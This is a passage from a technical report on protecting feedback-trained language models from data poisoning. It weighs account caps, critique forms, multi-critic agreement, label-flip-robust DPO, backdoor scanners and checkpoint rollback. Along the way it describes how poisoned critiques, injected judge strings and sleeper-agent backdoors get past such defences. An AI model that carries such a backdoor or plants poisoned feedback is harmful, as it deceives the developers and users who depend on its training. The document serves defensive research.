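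Even without extra accounts, an attacker may get enough poisoned critiques past the cap to succeed. Hillel and colleagues planted false financial news with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, and five capped accounts can still supply 100 critiques. Lowering the cap to five per account would cut the hostile critiques to 25 but also discard nearly three-quarters of the honest ones. The poisoning rate would stay at about 1%, because hostile accounts are 1% of all accounts and every account would count equally.

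Caps on critiques per account remove more honest feedback when honest people differ in how much they write. If 45 honest accounts wrote 100 critiques each and 450 wrote ten each, a cap of 20 would remove 40% of the honest critiques, many of them perhaps from the most committed reviewers. The poisoning rate would fall only to 1.8%.

It may be better to count how many different accounts use each phrase. For a feedback-conditional policy, a developer could admit a phrase to the pool of conditions only after 20 accounts had used it. Five hostile accounts could then never get a phrase of their own into the pool, however much they wrote. The developer would lose some unusual but honest wording, and an attacker with 20 accounts could still succeed.

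None of these limits restrains a compromised critic model, because it is a single contributor that writes every critique. But if the developer kept a record of which version of the critic wrote each critique and which text it had read, they would at least know what to remove after discovering the problem.

### Forms and second opinions

A developer can also have critics fill in a form. Suppose the form asks whether the answer is right or wrong, which of eight types of error it contains, and in which of 16 parts of the answer the error occurs. The form can be filled in 2 × 8 × 16 = 256 ways, so it carries at most eight bits, the same as eight binary votes. An attacker can't use it to plant a phrase or web address, but could still fill it in falsely to favour one kind of answer.

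A form loses some of the detail that made written feedback attractive. Song and colleagues found that replacing critiques with a bare verdict reduced the benefit of one of their methods, and a form would probably work better than a verdict but less well than a critique. A rubric is a similar compromise, but an attacker who can edit it can bias every score.

If people write freely and a model converts their comments into the form, that model still reads any hostile text in them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested a comparable step for agents, in which a model parses a tool's output and removes the parts that could trigger an attack. The extra processing led to more mistakes when there was no attack. A looser instruction to summarize is less dependable than a fixed form, since SkillOpt's analyst dropped exact values from spreadsheet tasks but kept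 a two-word payload from trivia questions.

Requiring independent critics to agree could stop an injection that fools only some of them. If each of three critics obeys a hidden instruction 30% of the time, and they err independently, all three obey it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If they are copies of one model, the figure could be close to 30%. Different models are only partly independent, since JudgeDeceiver's injected strings usually worked on commercial judges too, and a committee of seven models sometimes failed.

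Agreement is harder to define for written critiques than for scores, because two honest critics seldom choose the same words. The developer would have to compare the points they make and drop any point that only one of them raises. This would remove a planted phrase, but it would also discard a correct report of an error that only one critic noticed. Using multiple critics would cost several times as much as using one. Comparing critiques also can't verify personal preferences, since a second critic doesn't know whether a user wanted a shorter answer.

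### Separate validation data and fixed conditions

Validation data from a separate source keeps an attacker from rewarding the planted behaviour when the developer chooses between versions. The developer may need only a few hundred questions and answers from people who play no part in the feedback. But this does not stop a rule that leaves the score unchanged, because a system like SkillOpt can still adopt it alongside a useful edit.

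The developer of a feedback-conditional policy can write the conditions instead of drawing them from a pool of critiques. If the developer wrote 20 favourable conditions and used only those, in online training and in the finished product, a planted phrase could not return through the pool. But offline training might still have tied a behaviour to the phrase, and a user could include the phrase in a request. The developer should therefore also prevent users from typing the special markers that surround a condition.

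Fixed conditions offer no protection if a compromised critic has attached a behaviour to ordinary praise, because the developer's conditions would also be ordinary praise. Fixed conditions might also make the policy perform worse unless they were worded like real critics' feedback.

### Preference training that tolerates flipped labels

A developer who trains on votes can try to limit the effect of false ones mathematically. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on their earlier finding that flipping a label in a simplified form of DPO always shifts the gradient by an amount that is fixed for each pair of answers. They score each pair by the size of that shift. The score is the same whichever answer got the vote, so a developer can calculate it from poisoned data. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest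 scores, without identifying which labels are false. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

With N pairs and at most K flipped labels, they prove that the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data by no more than

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K),

where S is the sum of the removed scores and δ is the highest remaining score. The first term limits the error from throwing away good data, and the second limits the effect of the flips that remain.

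Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and up to 100 flips, the removed pairs score 0.15 each, and the highest remaining score is 0.10. The first term is 0.0025 and the second is about 0.0010, for a total of 0.0035. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most S / N, which is 0.0015. The proven limit is therefore looser than the one ordinary DPO already has. This holds for any numbers because the formula includes S / N.

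Trimming can still help in practice if the removed pairs resemble the rest, so that losing them changes little. In this example, it would reduce the flips' maximum effect from 0.0015 to 0.0010. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments, hard trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring pairs.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on the number of flips and that training stays close to its starting point. The proof covers a log-linear policy, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. Large language models don't work this way, and the researchers' tests of more complex policies are small and preliminary. The result also doesn't extend to critiques, because the attacker in the proof can only reverse a vote, while someone who writes a critique can choose among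 many effects.

### Testing the finished model

After training, a developer can run the same prompts with and without each common condition and look for unexpected differences. A feedback-conditional policy is supposed to answer differently under different conditions, so a difference alone isn't suspicious, and the developer also needs a comparison model. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make agents issue hidden commands to their tools, trained a comparison model on the same conversations without the poisoned half. This showed that the trigger came from the poisoned data and not from the base model.

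Such tests are practical when the set of conditions is small. If a condition produces a planted behaviour 1% of the time, 300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Testing 20 conditions this way requires 6,000 answers. Someone must still recognise the behaviour, and checking whether the model completed its task isn't enough. In *SilentCall*, 95% to 97% of the malicious commands accompanied the command that the user wanted.

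Testing a model under common conditions would miss a trigger phrase that appears 50 times in half a million critiques, so the developer might search for unknown triggers instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, which makes ordinary testing ineffective. Microsoft's scanner looks for signs that a model has memorized poisoned examples and for unusual patterns of attention, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Microsoft tested it on 47 poisoned models. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has. It can't repair a model, so the main option after a detection is to discard the model.

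Another defence is to have AI agents inspect a model's weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the edits when an attacker creates a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. Training on poisoned critiques would probably change far more of the network, so agents may not be able to identify those changes.

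Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed patterns of internal activity that several backdoors share. Suppressing one pattern reduced the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 98%, but reduced the success of a backdoor that produces a fixed threatening sentence by only 8%. They also suppressed the shared patterns during training, which made backdoors less likely to form and didn't require the poisoned examples or the trigger. However, they had to build their own backdoored models to find the patterns. It is also unclear whether a feedback-conditional policy could still learn its legitimate conditions if a developer suppressed these patterns.

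### Rolling back

If a test finds a backdoor, further clean training is a poor way to remove it. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in two small coding models, and clean reinforcement learning then restored the models' ordinary performance without weakening the backdoors. A developer would do better to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the poison entered and retrain without the suspect critiques.

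That checkpoint may not exist. The pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues hardly worked until later training had turned the model into an agent, so every checkpoint from that later training would already contain the poison. The Microsoft report *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers therefore have reason to protect their checkpoints as carefully as their data, for example by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one in a separate place.

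The more often a company updates its model, the more updates a rollback has to undo. If a company released a new version every five hours, roughly the pace Cursor describes, and took three days to act on a problem, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, it would have to undo about 14 updates. If it had recorded who wrote each critique, it could repeat that training without the critiques from hostile accounts and keep most of what the model had learned from everyone else.
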